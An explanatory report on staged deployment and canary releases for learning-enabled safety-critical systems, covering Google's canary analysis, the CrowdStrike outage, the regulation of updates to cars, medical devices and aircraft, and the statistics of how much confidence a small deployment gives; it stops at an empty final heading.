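# Staged Deployment and Canary Release for Learning-Enabled Safety-Critical Systems

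## What staged deployment is and what it assumes

Staged deployment means introducing a new system, or a new version of an existing one, in steps of increasing scale, where each step depends on the results of the last. Web companies do this with server software, carmakers with driving software, and AI companies with new models. In software, it usually takes the form of a canary release, in which a small share of machines or users gets the new version first and engineers compare them with the rest before going further. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners took underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

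The case for staged deployment starts from the limits of testing. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for engineers who keep large services running, argues that a test environment never quite matches the live one and that tests never cover every situation, so some defects will reach users. Releasing to everyone at once exposes every user to those defects. Google also found that new programs and new configuration files triggered most of its incidents, so it makes sense to monitor a system closely when it changes.

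### One canary release, step by step

Suppose the new version of a web service that looks up product prices has a defect that makes it fail 20 percent of requests. The engineers first choose the canary machines. They can pick them at random or start with the company's own employees, one region, or one brand. Some or all of the machines that keep the old version become the control group.

Next, the engineers route a share of the traffic to the canary. If the canary receives 5 percent of requests and fails 20 percent of those, 1 percent of all requests fail, compared with 20 percent without a canary. The defect is also easy to miss, because an overall error rate of 1 percent can look like ordinary noise. The engineers therefore have to count errors separately for each version, which makes the defect obvious.

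A canary's size and duration are a compromise. It needs enough traffic, of enough variety, to represent the whole. Performance faults tend to appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss them. Measurements can also be poorly chosen. For example, if a canary has run for only thirty minutes, a count of errors per hour includes errors from before it began. Google's engineers advise using perhaps a dozen measurements at most, and running one canary at a time so that two changes do not affect each other's results.

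Google has automated the comparison between canary and control machines. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a shared tool (CAS) that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. CAS never alters the machines. A separate rollout tool installs the new version on the canary machines, then sends CAS a request listing the canary machines, the control machines and the period to compare. CAS needs at least five minutes of data. It fetches measurements for both groups and runs a set of checks, each of which applies a statistical test to one measurement. For example, one check might test whether the canary's crash rate is significantly higher than the control group's, and another whether both groups load a similar amount of data into memory. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. CAS returns PASS or FAIL, or NONE if it could not reach a verdict because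 an underlying system was down. The designers deliberately left out p-values and confidence scores because each rollout tool would have needed its own rules for acting on them.

A PASS means only that the canary is not meaningfully worse than the control group. If both groups are equally broken, for example because a bad canary has clogged a database they share, the comparison can still pass, so Google's engineers recommend using absolute limits as well. CAS also records which checks usually fail for a given program and ignores those failures. This prevents many false alarms, but if an engineer keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, CAS will eventually treat the anomaly as normal. Engineers have also ignored FAIL verdicts and pushed broken releases.

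After a PASS, the rollout tool widens the release. The first, smallest stage relies on coarse signals such as crashes and failed requests, and larger stages allow measurements that need more data. Each stage must run without problems for a set time, called the observation period, before the next begins. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* reports that Amazon typically waits at least one hour after the first machine, at least twelve hours after the first group of regions and two to four hours after each later group. A team can also require a minimum amount of use, such as a hundred requests to a particular function, so that a stage doesn't pass merely because it had little traffic.

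A FAIL is followed by rollback, which returns machines or users to the earlier version. This is nearly trivial for a web service because the old version is still running. *Canary Release* (2014), a short definition for programmers, describes rollback as simply rerouting users to the old version.

The number of incidents that canary releases prevent is hard to establish, because nobody can observe an outage that did not happen. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Davidovič and Beyer write that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a written review, and that teams without it have noticeably more of them. These are operators' estimates about their own tools, and teams that adopt CAS may also be more careful in other ways. Google's team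 considered an experiment in which CAS would ignore failures in a random subset of releases, but dropped the idea because the severity of outages varies too much to give a clear signal.

### Shadow running, full switches and pilots

Several other practices resemble a canary release but produce different evidence. One is blue/green deployment, in which the operator keeps two complete copies of a service, installs the new version on the idle copy and then moves all traffic to it at once. The operator can switch back quickly, but there is no control group, so engineers can only compare the service before and after the switch, and much else changes over time. Google's engineers give the example of a Monday release, after which the comparison is between a weekend and a working day. Any defect in the new version also affects every user until the operator switches back.

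In shadow running, the new version processes live inputs and records what it would do, while the old version stays in control. For a web service, this means copying each request to both versions and discarding the new version's replies. Physical systems can do it too. Electrek (2017) reported that Tesla was sending new Autopilot software to all cars with its second-generation hardware in what Elon Musk called "non-actuating mode", in which the software ran but did not steer or brake. Musk planned to switch it on by the end of the week if it looked reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow running after offline tests, simulator stress tests and a replay of recorded operation, and before a limited canary. Full deployment follows only once the operator has tested monitoring and rollback.

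Shadow running is attractive because it exposes nobody to the new version's mistakes, but for the same reason it can't show the consequences of those mistakes. If the new driving software would have braked a second earlier, the log records the braking command but not how the car behind would have reacted, and the next camera image still reflects what the old version did. Web services have a milder form of this problem. When the live version and its shadow share a cache (a store of recent answers), each can find answers the other has just stored, which makes the new version look faster than it is.

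Pilot operation of a physical system differs from a staged web release. A web service runs on many interchangeable machines, so an operator can split its traffic in any proportion, but a robot arm has one set of motors. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) draws this contrast and adds that a robot's shadow run has to take place in a parallel simulator, and that the limits that matter for a robot concern force and collisions instead of error budgets. A pilot therefore usually runs a few whole machines in a small part of the operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks the system is intended for. There may be no earlier version to act as a control group. Rollback restores the software but cannot undo injuries the machine has already caused.

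Standard canary tools change the cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed system during the trial. This is harmless for a web service, but Qin, Boukhers and Luan (2026) argue in *ICAN-Deploy* that for a certified robot it breaks the claim that the machine in use is the one that passed, so every canary requires a new certification. They instead compute the fingerprint from the names of the robot's capabilities, so the versions behind those names can change without altering it. The fingerprint stayed constant over 100 canary cycles on a simulated robot arm. This answers the formal objection, but it does not show that the original evidence still describes how the arm moves under a new version.

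### Systems that learn from data

A learning-enabled system has at least one function that comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include a car's pedestrian detector and software that marks suspected tumours on a scan. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs match the training examples well on average.

A learning-enabled system can change in two ways. A locked model keeps its parameters fixed while in use. To update it, developers train a replacement, usually on newer or additional data, and install it as a new version. Because both versions are fixed, a canary release can compare them, and operators can roll back to the old one if needed. A model that keeps learning in use adjusts its parameters as new data arrive, so it gradually becomes different from the model that was tested. If each machine learns from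 its own surroundings, machines that started out identical will also come to differ from one another. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* that the standard methods for continuous adaptation have no mechanism for detecting and undoing a step that made the model worse. An operator could add one by saving and testing snapshots of the model, which would in effect serve as versions.

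Retraining a locked model is easier to control but also has risks. Developers usually retrain because of drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers that slowly makes an old model wrong. A broken data feed can trigger the same alarm as drift, and developers who then retrain on the corrupted data produce a model worse than the one it replaces. Developers must also compare the old and new models while conditions are shifting, which engineers releasing ordinary software seldom have to do. Sadeghian and colleagues note that canary practice for retrained models has had little formal study.

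In their own experiment, they ran seven policies on thirteen data streams. One policy put every retrained model through a two-stage canary and could roll it back. They predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than the others, but it did. When the score penalized a retraining no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the net score on eleven of the thirteen streams. A likely reason is that an outdated model keeps answering most requests while the canary runs. However, the score weighted all wrong predictions equally, so the result is weak evidence about settings where one particular error can injure somebody.

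A more fundamental reason for caution about retraining is that it can affect cases beyond those it is meant to fix. When a programmer fixes one rule in ordinary software, the other rules stay as they were. The fix can still cause trouble elsewhere, but colleagues can read the changed lines and trace what depends on them. A neural network has no separate rule for cyclists at dusk, because the same parameters contribute to many judgements. Retraining adjusts those parameters to reduce the average error over all the examples, which does not protect cases the old model got right unless the developers add a safeguard.

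The result can be a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Average scores can hide regressions. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images and its replacement makes 80. The new model may have fixed 20 errors and introduced none, or fixed 90 and introduced 70, and the overall score would be the same. Those 70 new errors could be in sunny scenes, where developers who meant only to improve detection in snow may have no particular reason to look.

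### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's faulty update is the best-known recent failure of an unstaged release, and it is a useful baseline because it involved no retraining. The main component of the company's security software, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The sensor received two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor, including its machine-learning models, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, "Rapid Response Content", was released without stages and consisted of small configuration files that told the sensor which suspicious behaviour to look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president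 of the company, testified in the hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) that CrowdStrike released ten to twelve of these files a day and distributed them to all customers "in one session".

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of 19 July 2024 to a sensor version from February of that year. That version introduced a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule of that type, in testing and in the first four releases, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in that field. The program that validated new rules was built on the assumption that all 21 values would be present, so it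 approved the rule. Windows crashed when the sensors tried to read the missing value.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines but many of them in businesses that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled surgery. One insurer put the losses at $5.4 billion, a figure that Representative Eric Swalwell cited at the hearing. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and at first technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent of sensors were back online ten days later.

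A canary release to a few thousand varied Windows machines would very probably have exposed the defect, which appeared almost at once and could not be mistaken for noise. But staging had already failed to catch the faulty code, which was released in stages in February. It passed every stage because nothing at the time exercised the 21st field. Four uneventful releases then added to the company's confidence.

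CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made the sensor check the length of its input before reading, and began to test each new rule inside the component that interprets it. It also started to treat configuration files like code. New rules now go through canary testing and then to successively wider rings of machines, with an observation period at each ring, and customers can choose to receive them early, later or not at all. The following summer, CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported that customers could also lock machines to a specific content version and that sensors could detect repeated crashes and restart in a safe mode. Meyers told the subcommittee that customers who delay updates also go without the newest information about threats.

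Three months after the outage, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), joint guidance to which CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google contributed. The agencies ask manufacturers to take every code and configuration change through planning, testing, internal use, a canary release and a controlled rollout, and to use the results in the next round of planning. They want written thresholds for acceptable error rates, a way to stop a rollout in an emergency, and a recovery plan for cases where automatic rollback is impossible. They also want companies to treat near misses as real incidents. They say customers should have a say in when updates arrive, but warn them against staying on old versions for long, since attackers study new security patches to find the holes in unpatched machines. The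 guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for the size of a canary or the length of an observation period, so each company has to set its own.

### The five assumptions

A stage that goes well is a good reason to begin the next one only if certain things are true. Ordinary web software meets these conditions so often that engineers rarely need to spell them out:

1. The early stage resembles full use. A random 5 percent of requests to a price-lookup service contains much the same mix as the other 95 percent.
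2. Failures show in time, before the observation period ends. Rare failures defeat small samples, but a version that fails one request in five shows up in a busy server's error counts within minutes.
3. The evidence still applies to the version in use. With a reproducible build, the last server to be updated runs the same program as the first canary machine.
4. Harm is limited and reversible. A shopper who gets an error page can reload it, and the operator can send the next request to the old version.
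5. Supervisors catch errors. The engineer on call sees a FAIL verdict and stops the rollout before the next stage begins.

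## What the rules for cars, medical devices and aircraft require of an update

An approval normally covers one design, so when a manufacturer updates the software in an approved car, scanner or aircraft, somebody has to decide whether the evidence behind the approval still applies. Regulators differ on which updates need a new approval, what the manufacturer must show, and whether the update has to reach users in stages. Their rules are evidence of accepted practice but not of how well it works, and several of the rules below are too new for anybody to have measured that.

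### Medical devices: approving the change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for models that developers expect to retrain. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, by default, a manufacturer needs a new marketing submission each time it significantly modifies a device. The usual trigger is a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in what the device is for. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily meet that test, and a company that retrains twice a year would always have an application pending.

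In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the company can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all three main routes to the US market, from the route for devices that closely resemble one already on sale to the full premarket approval that the highest-risk devices need.

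A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a possible collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. The authorised version catches 92 percent of collapsed lungs and correctly passes over 90 percent of the other scans. The company expects hospitals to buy new X-ray machines whose images look slightly different. Its plan might read as follows:

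- **Planned change:** retrain the model on images from additional machines. The purpose of the software and the type of model stay the same.
- **Method:** collect images from at least ten hospitals, have three radiologists label them, and keep the test images apart from the training images. The new version must match the old one on both overall figures, and its detection rate must not fall by more than two percentage points on any type of machine.
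- **Impact assessment:** the main risk is that the model gets worse on older machines, and the test for each type of machine is there to catch it.

A year later the retrained model catches 95 percent of collapsed lungs overall, but its detection rate on images from portable bedside machines has dropped from 90 to 85 percent. The company cannot release it because it does not meet the plan's requirements. If the engineers fix the fault and the next version passes, they can release that version without asking the FDA again. If they also want the software to detect pneumonia, they need a new submission, because the FDA never reviewed that use.

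Checking each type of machine separately guards against regressions, but it depends on the test set. If the set contains only 100 collapsed lungs from bedside machines, a fall of two points is two patients, a difference chance could easily produce. The company also has to recognise that bedside machines need their own check.

The FDA says the scheme is meant to support iterative improvement of devices already in use. Under it, reviewers approve a procedure for making models that do not exist yet. A manufacturer can include a staged release in its update procedures but does not have to, and the guidance does not specify how many patients or hospitals a first stage must cover. Some hospitals compensate with silent trials, a form of shadow running. The guidance also allows local adaptation, where a model changes to suit one hospital's patients, which makes a control group harder to find because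 no other hospital has quite the same version.

### Cars: keeping an update within the approval

In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator acts afterwards, mainly through investigations and recalls. Over-the-air updates created a problem for type approval because they could make a car on the road differ from the one the authority had tested. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, addresses this. Zastrow (2021), presenting for the carmaker Stellantis, describes its objective as ensuring that a vehicle's software complies, and continues to comply, with the type approval.

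The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the procedures at any time. For each update, the manufacturer must then assess whether it affects any system that has type approval, whether it adds or alters functions that were absent when the authority approved the vehicle, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. The manufacturer records these findings, along with confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. If a change affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the required documentation, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or demand a further test report.

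It is much harder to judge whether old test results still hold after an update to a learned component. An engineer who changes a written rule for the windscreen wipers can argue that last year's braking tests remain valid. If a retrained network supplies the camera's view of the road to both steering and braking, it is hard to name a driving test whose result is certain to remain valid. Under a UN working document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not learn in the field, and retraining produces a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before it is released under Regulation 156. This is according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the UN's vehicle committees. The group behind the document plans to submit a formal reference document in June 2027.

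Regulation 156 does not require staging, so a manufacturer may send an update to all the intended vehicles at once. The manufacturer must be able to identify those vehicles and check that they are compatible, which would make a canary release easy to organise. The regulation does require a form of rollback. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement applies when a download breaks off halfway, but not when software installs correctly and then brakes late for cyclists.

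### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country that signed the 1998 treaty, including the United States, takes up through its own procedures. The other, Regulation 185, is for countries that use UN type approvals and is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so this can happen at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

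Both texts centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation requires the manufacturer to define the operating domain, run a safety management system with regular audits, and support its argument with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use them to revise its hazard analysis. The driving requirements are qualitative. For example, the system must not cause a collision, and must try to reduce the severity of one it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance threshold, so a small first fleet has no target to meet before the manufacturer enlarges it.

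The committees chose this flexibility deliberately. Japan's co-chair explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case can work under both type approval and self-certification, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists avoiding fragmented national approaches among the aims.

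Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, supported much of the draft in its comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, particularly the requirement that the safety case stay valid as software and operating domains change. Its main objection was that the draft asks for the safety of a "competent and careful human driver" without explaining how to establish equivalence. It also warned that without independent assessment a safety case could become a documentation exercise, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. It wanted companies to report the miles their systems drive as well as their crashes, because a crash count means little without the mileage. The motoring federation FIA was milder in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), which calls the rules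 the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Work on a second phase has begun. According to GlobalAutoRegs, at a meeting in Sydney in October 2026 the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, in which one defect affects many vehicles at once. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a failure of this kind. The Commission also proposed formal links from monitoring results to a review of the approval, and indicators that warn of danger before a crash. Researchers tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This result is encouraging for staged deployment because a small fleet will record near misses long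 before it records enough crashes to draw conclusions from. However, the drivers in the study were human, and a learned driving system may approach a crash differently.

Some newer systems use one model for the whole driving task, from camera image to steering decision. At the same meeting, Japan noted that such systems can be more flexible and cheaper to deploy, but that their decisions are hard to inspect and to trace after an accident. A company that retrains such a model can hardly argue that it changed only one function.

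The European Union has used a cap on vehicle numbers as a kind of stage. Its approval scheme for automated vehicles started with small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. Slides from DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, describe this as a first step, to be followed by collecting evidence of performance and then approving unlimited series, starting with automated parking. The slides give no standard for how good the evidence has to be.

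### California's permit stages

California comes closest to making staged deployment a legal requirement. Under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Companies must also submit a safety case that covers hardware, software and operations. Robotaxi companies must still meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*, 2026).

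The mileage figures are unusually concrete for this field. A 50,000-mile phase can reveal a system that makes frequent mistakes, but it is too short to confirm that a system is as safe as a human driver. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety case templates for autonomous vehicles, put the rate for conventional cars in the United States at about two crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would average 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles. A system with five times that crash rate would average 0.5, and would still finish the phase without a crash about 60 percent of the time.

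The miles also count towards a permit, not a particular software version. Developers normally update their software many times during testing, so a company may reach 50,000 miles across several versions, and the version it deploys may have driven few of them.

California can also scale back a deployment it has already permitted. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists a power to restrict fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions when public safety requires it. Previously, a regulator's main options were to leave a permit alone or suspend it. The department now also requires data on miles travelled, as Consumer Reports asked the federal regulator to do. Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, told The Robot Report that the rules support the industry's growth by adding safety, transparency and accountability.

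### UL 4600: revising the argument from field data

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Like the UN rules, it requires a safety case and does not prescribe a particular technology or pass mark. Its distinctive feature is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, used to test whether a claim in the safety case is still true.

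Suppose a company argues that its car is safe because the camera system misses a pedestrian at a crossing no more than once in 10,000 encounters, and the radar can cover for misses that rare. Field logs then show three misses in 10,000. Nobody was hurt, because the radar worked each time. Under UL 4600 the company must still improve the camera system or find a sound argument that tolerates the higher rate, since part of its original argument is false. After an update, the company must likewise work out which claims the change could undermine and renew the evidence for them.

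This is the most direct use of field data in the vehicle rules covered here. It lets a company act on a precursor without waiting for an injury. However, the company chooses the indicators and thresholds, so the method is only as strict as the safety case and its assessor. The standard does not specify how large a first fleet should be or how long it should run.

### Aircraft: approval by development process

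Civil aviation judges whether software is safe by how developers build it. The main standard is DO-178C, which US and European authorities accept. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they look for code that serves no requirement. They also measure which parts of the code the tests exercise.

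For an update to aircraft software, engineers carry out a change impact analysis to identify what the change could affect, then repeat the relevant verification. The aviation authority normally approves major changes, while an approved design organisation can approve minor ones. DO-178C has no canary stage, and the new version must meet the standard's objectives before it enters service.

A neural network can satisfy all of these checks even though some of them no longer serve their purpose. Its code is mostly short loops that multiply and add, so developers can report almost complete code coverage after testing a single image. But the network's behaviour comes from its parameters, and nobody can trace one of several million parameters to the requirement to detect a runway.

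The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. It described the approach in a 2024 concept paper and included it in a formal proposal in November 2025. Developers must show that their training and test data represent the operating domain, that the trained model performs well on unseen data, and that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained model. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In it, EASA also expects developers to record data in service so that they can check the safety assessment against real flights.

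The paper covers only locked models, not those that continue to learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems in its 2024 roadmap, and recommends introducing AI incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses. This stages deployment by application, so a model might, for example, advise a pilot about parking positions long before a similar one helps to land the aircraft.

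### Credit for a product that has worked well

Some standards let a long record of safe operation replace part of the usual development evidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, calls such a component "proven in use". ISO 26262, the equivalent for cars, has a similar provision, and DO-178C lets applicants propose service history as supporting evidence. This helps with older components that work well but lack the documents a modern standard demands.

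These provisions contain some of the few precise figures for field evidence. Under an annex to IEC 61508, supporting a failure rate with 95 percent confidence requires a failure-free operating time of about three divided by that rate. The standard's most lenient level for systems in continuous use is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which requires about 300,000 failure-free hours. The strictest level requires about 300 million hours. ISO 26262 requires 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident for the most critical car functions, at a lower confidence of 70 percent. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take three years to accumulate that.

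These figures apply only if the past use resembles the intended use and the manufacturer has a reliable way of learning about failures. The record also covers only a specific configuration, so if developers change the component, they must either show that the change does not affect the safety argument or collect the evidence again. This is manageable for a valve controller that changes once in ten years, but a driving model that developers retrain every few weeks will never run long enough in one version. Whether some of the old record can still count after an update is a separate mathematical question.

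### Phased roll-out in safety case templates

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues contain the most explicit advice on staging a machine-learning update. The safety consultancy Adelard produced them for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each template sets out claims, arguments, evidence and "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold.

The template for changes requires developers to argue that the change is the right one, that they have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that their organisation can cope with future changes. After retraining, they should run regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. However, equal overall performance can hide regressions.

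The template lists as defeaters the possibilities that a change is too complex to specify and that developers have no practicable controls for changes to a learned component. In both cases, where other evidence falls short, it suggests deploying in a limited capacity first to gain confidence. This is sensible, but if developers cannot specify what has changed, they will struggle to choose measurements that would show whether the first stage went well.

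Bloomfield and colleagues also note a hazard that web engineers seldom face. During a phased release, several versions of a vehicle share the road, and developers must make sure they interact safely. Two cars that give way under slightly different rules could mispredict each other's movements at a junction. Delay is another drawback. The paper advises weighing the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the old version in place, which may be greater if that version has a critical flaw. It does not suggest how many vehicles a first phase should include or how long it should last.

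### How the regimes compare

| Regime | What prompts a review | Main evidence | Staged release | Amount of field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A change outside the plan | Tests agreed in advance | Optional | None set |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved system | The maker's assessment, sometimes a new test report | Not required | None set |
| UN automated driving rules | Approval of a vehicle type | Safety case, audits, monitoring | No fleet sizes set | None set |
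| California permits | Moving to the next permit phase | Test miles and a safety case | Required for the permit | 50,000 or 500,000 miles per testing phase |
| UL 4600 | A change or field result that undermines a claim | Safety case with indicators | Left to the company | Chosen by the company |
| DO-178C | Any software change, by its impact | Development records and tests | Not required | None set |
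| Proven in use | A change to the component or its use | Operating record | Not applicable | Up to 1.2 billion hours |

Most of these regimes judge a change before release, for good reasons. Injuries are irreversible, so regulators want to find defects before the public does, and a decision before release gives the manufacturer a clear answer. This approach suits components whose developers can predict what a change will affect. It suits retrained models less well, because they can regress in situations that nobody thought to test.

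Field evidence could fill that gap, but the rules offer little guidance on how much to collect. California requires 50,000 miles, about 1,700 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour, alongside a safety case as a condition for the next permit. ISO 26262 requires roughly 700,000 times as many hours before an operating record can replace development evidence for the most critical functions. A company that wants to enlarge its fleet after a few weeks with a new version will usually have an amount of evidence between the two, and none of these rules specifies how much confidence that amount supports.

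## How much confidence a small deployment can give

### Counting mishaps

A new version that has run for a while without trouble could still have a fairly high failure rate. Suppose each trial, such as a request, a trip or a mile, fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no failures, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 requests without an error are enough to put a canary's failure rate below 1 percent, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million requests without an error.

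Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the basis for the operating hours in IEC 61508. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also expect drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, which can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same applies to canary releases. If engineers count only crashes, a clean record is little evidence that the new version gives correct answers.

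Comparing the new version with the old one also takes a lot of data. Suppose the old version has one mishap per million miles, a rate the company knows from long experience, and the new version has twice that rate. Over 10 million canary miles, the old version would average 10 mishaps and the new one 20, though the actual counts vary by chance. If the engineers stop the rollout at 16 or more mishaps, they have about a 5 percent chance of stopping a version that is as safe as the old one and about an 84 percent chance of stopping one with twice the mishap rate.

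Smaller canaries do much worse. In this table, the alarm is the lowest number of mishaps that keeps false alarms to 5 percent or less:

| Canary miles | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubled rate | Chance of catching a tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 mishaps | 0.5% | 2% | 26% |
| 1 million | 4 mishaps | 2% | 14% | 99% |
| 10 million | 16 mishaps | 5% | 84% | Nearly 100% |

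A small canary can therefore expose a disastrous version but will usually miss one that is only somewhat worse. Even after 10 million miles, a version with a 20 percent higher mishap rate would set off the alarm only about 16 percent of the time. The figures also assume that the company knows the old version's mishap rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a control group that also drives 10 million miles, its chance of catching a doubled rate drops to about 50 percent.

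A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need five and a half months to cover 10 million miles. By then the bad version would have caused about 20 mishaps, ten more than the old version would have. Counting near misses would reveal the difference sooner, provided that they rise and fall with injuries.

### Proving that a car is safe

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer, 275 million miles, follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

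This is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Even a car with half the human fatality rate would pass only about 22 percent of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances for cars that do have accidents:

| Goal, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
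|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that cars 20 percent safer than humans really are safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement. If the researchers accepted a 50 percent chance, 5 billion miles would be enough to detect an improvement in the death rate. For cars that are only 5 percent safer than humans, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

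Ten million miles of driving are too few to support statistical conclusions about deaths or small differences, but they are enough for some conclusions about crashes. By the RAND researchers' own figures, 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show that a system matches the human crash rate, and 10 million miles are usually enough to detect a version that crashes twice as often as the old one. Their claim, as quoted in Fortune (2016), that even 10 million miles would not allow any statistical conclusion about safety is therefore too sweeping for crashes.

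Driverless fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, but the number of miles needed to demonstrate safety has not changed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone before they sell the cars. They recommended simulation and other tests, pilot studies, and regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in, but warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

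### Ultra-high reliability

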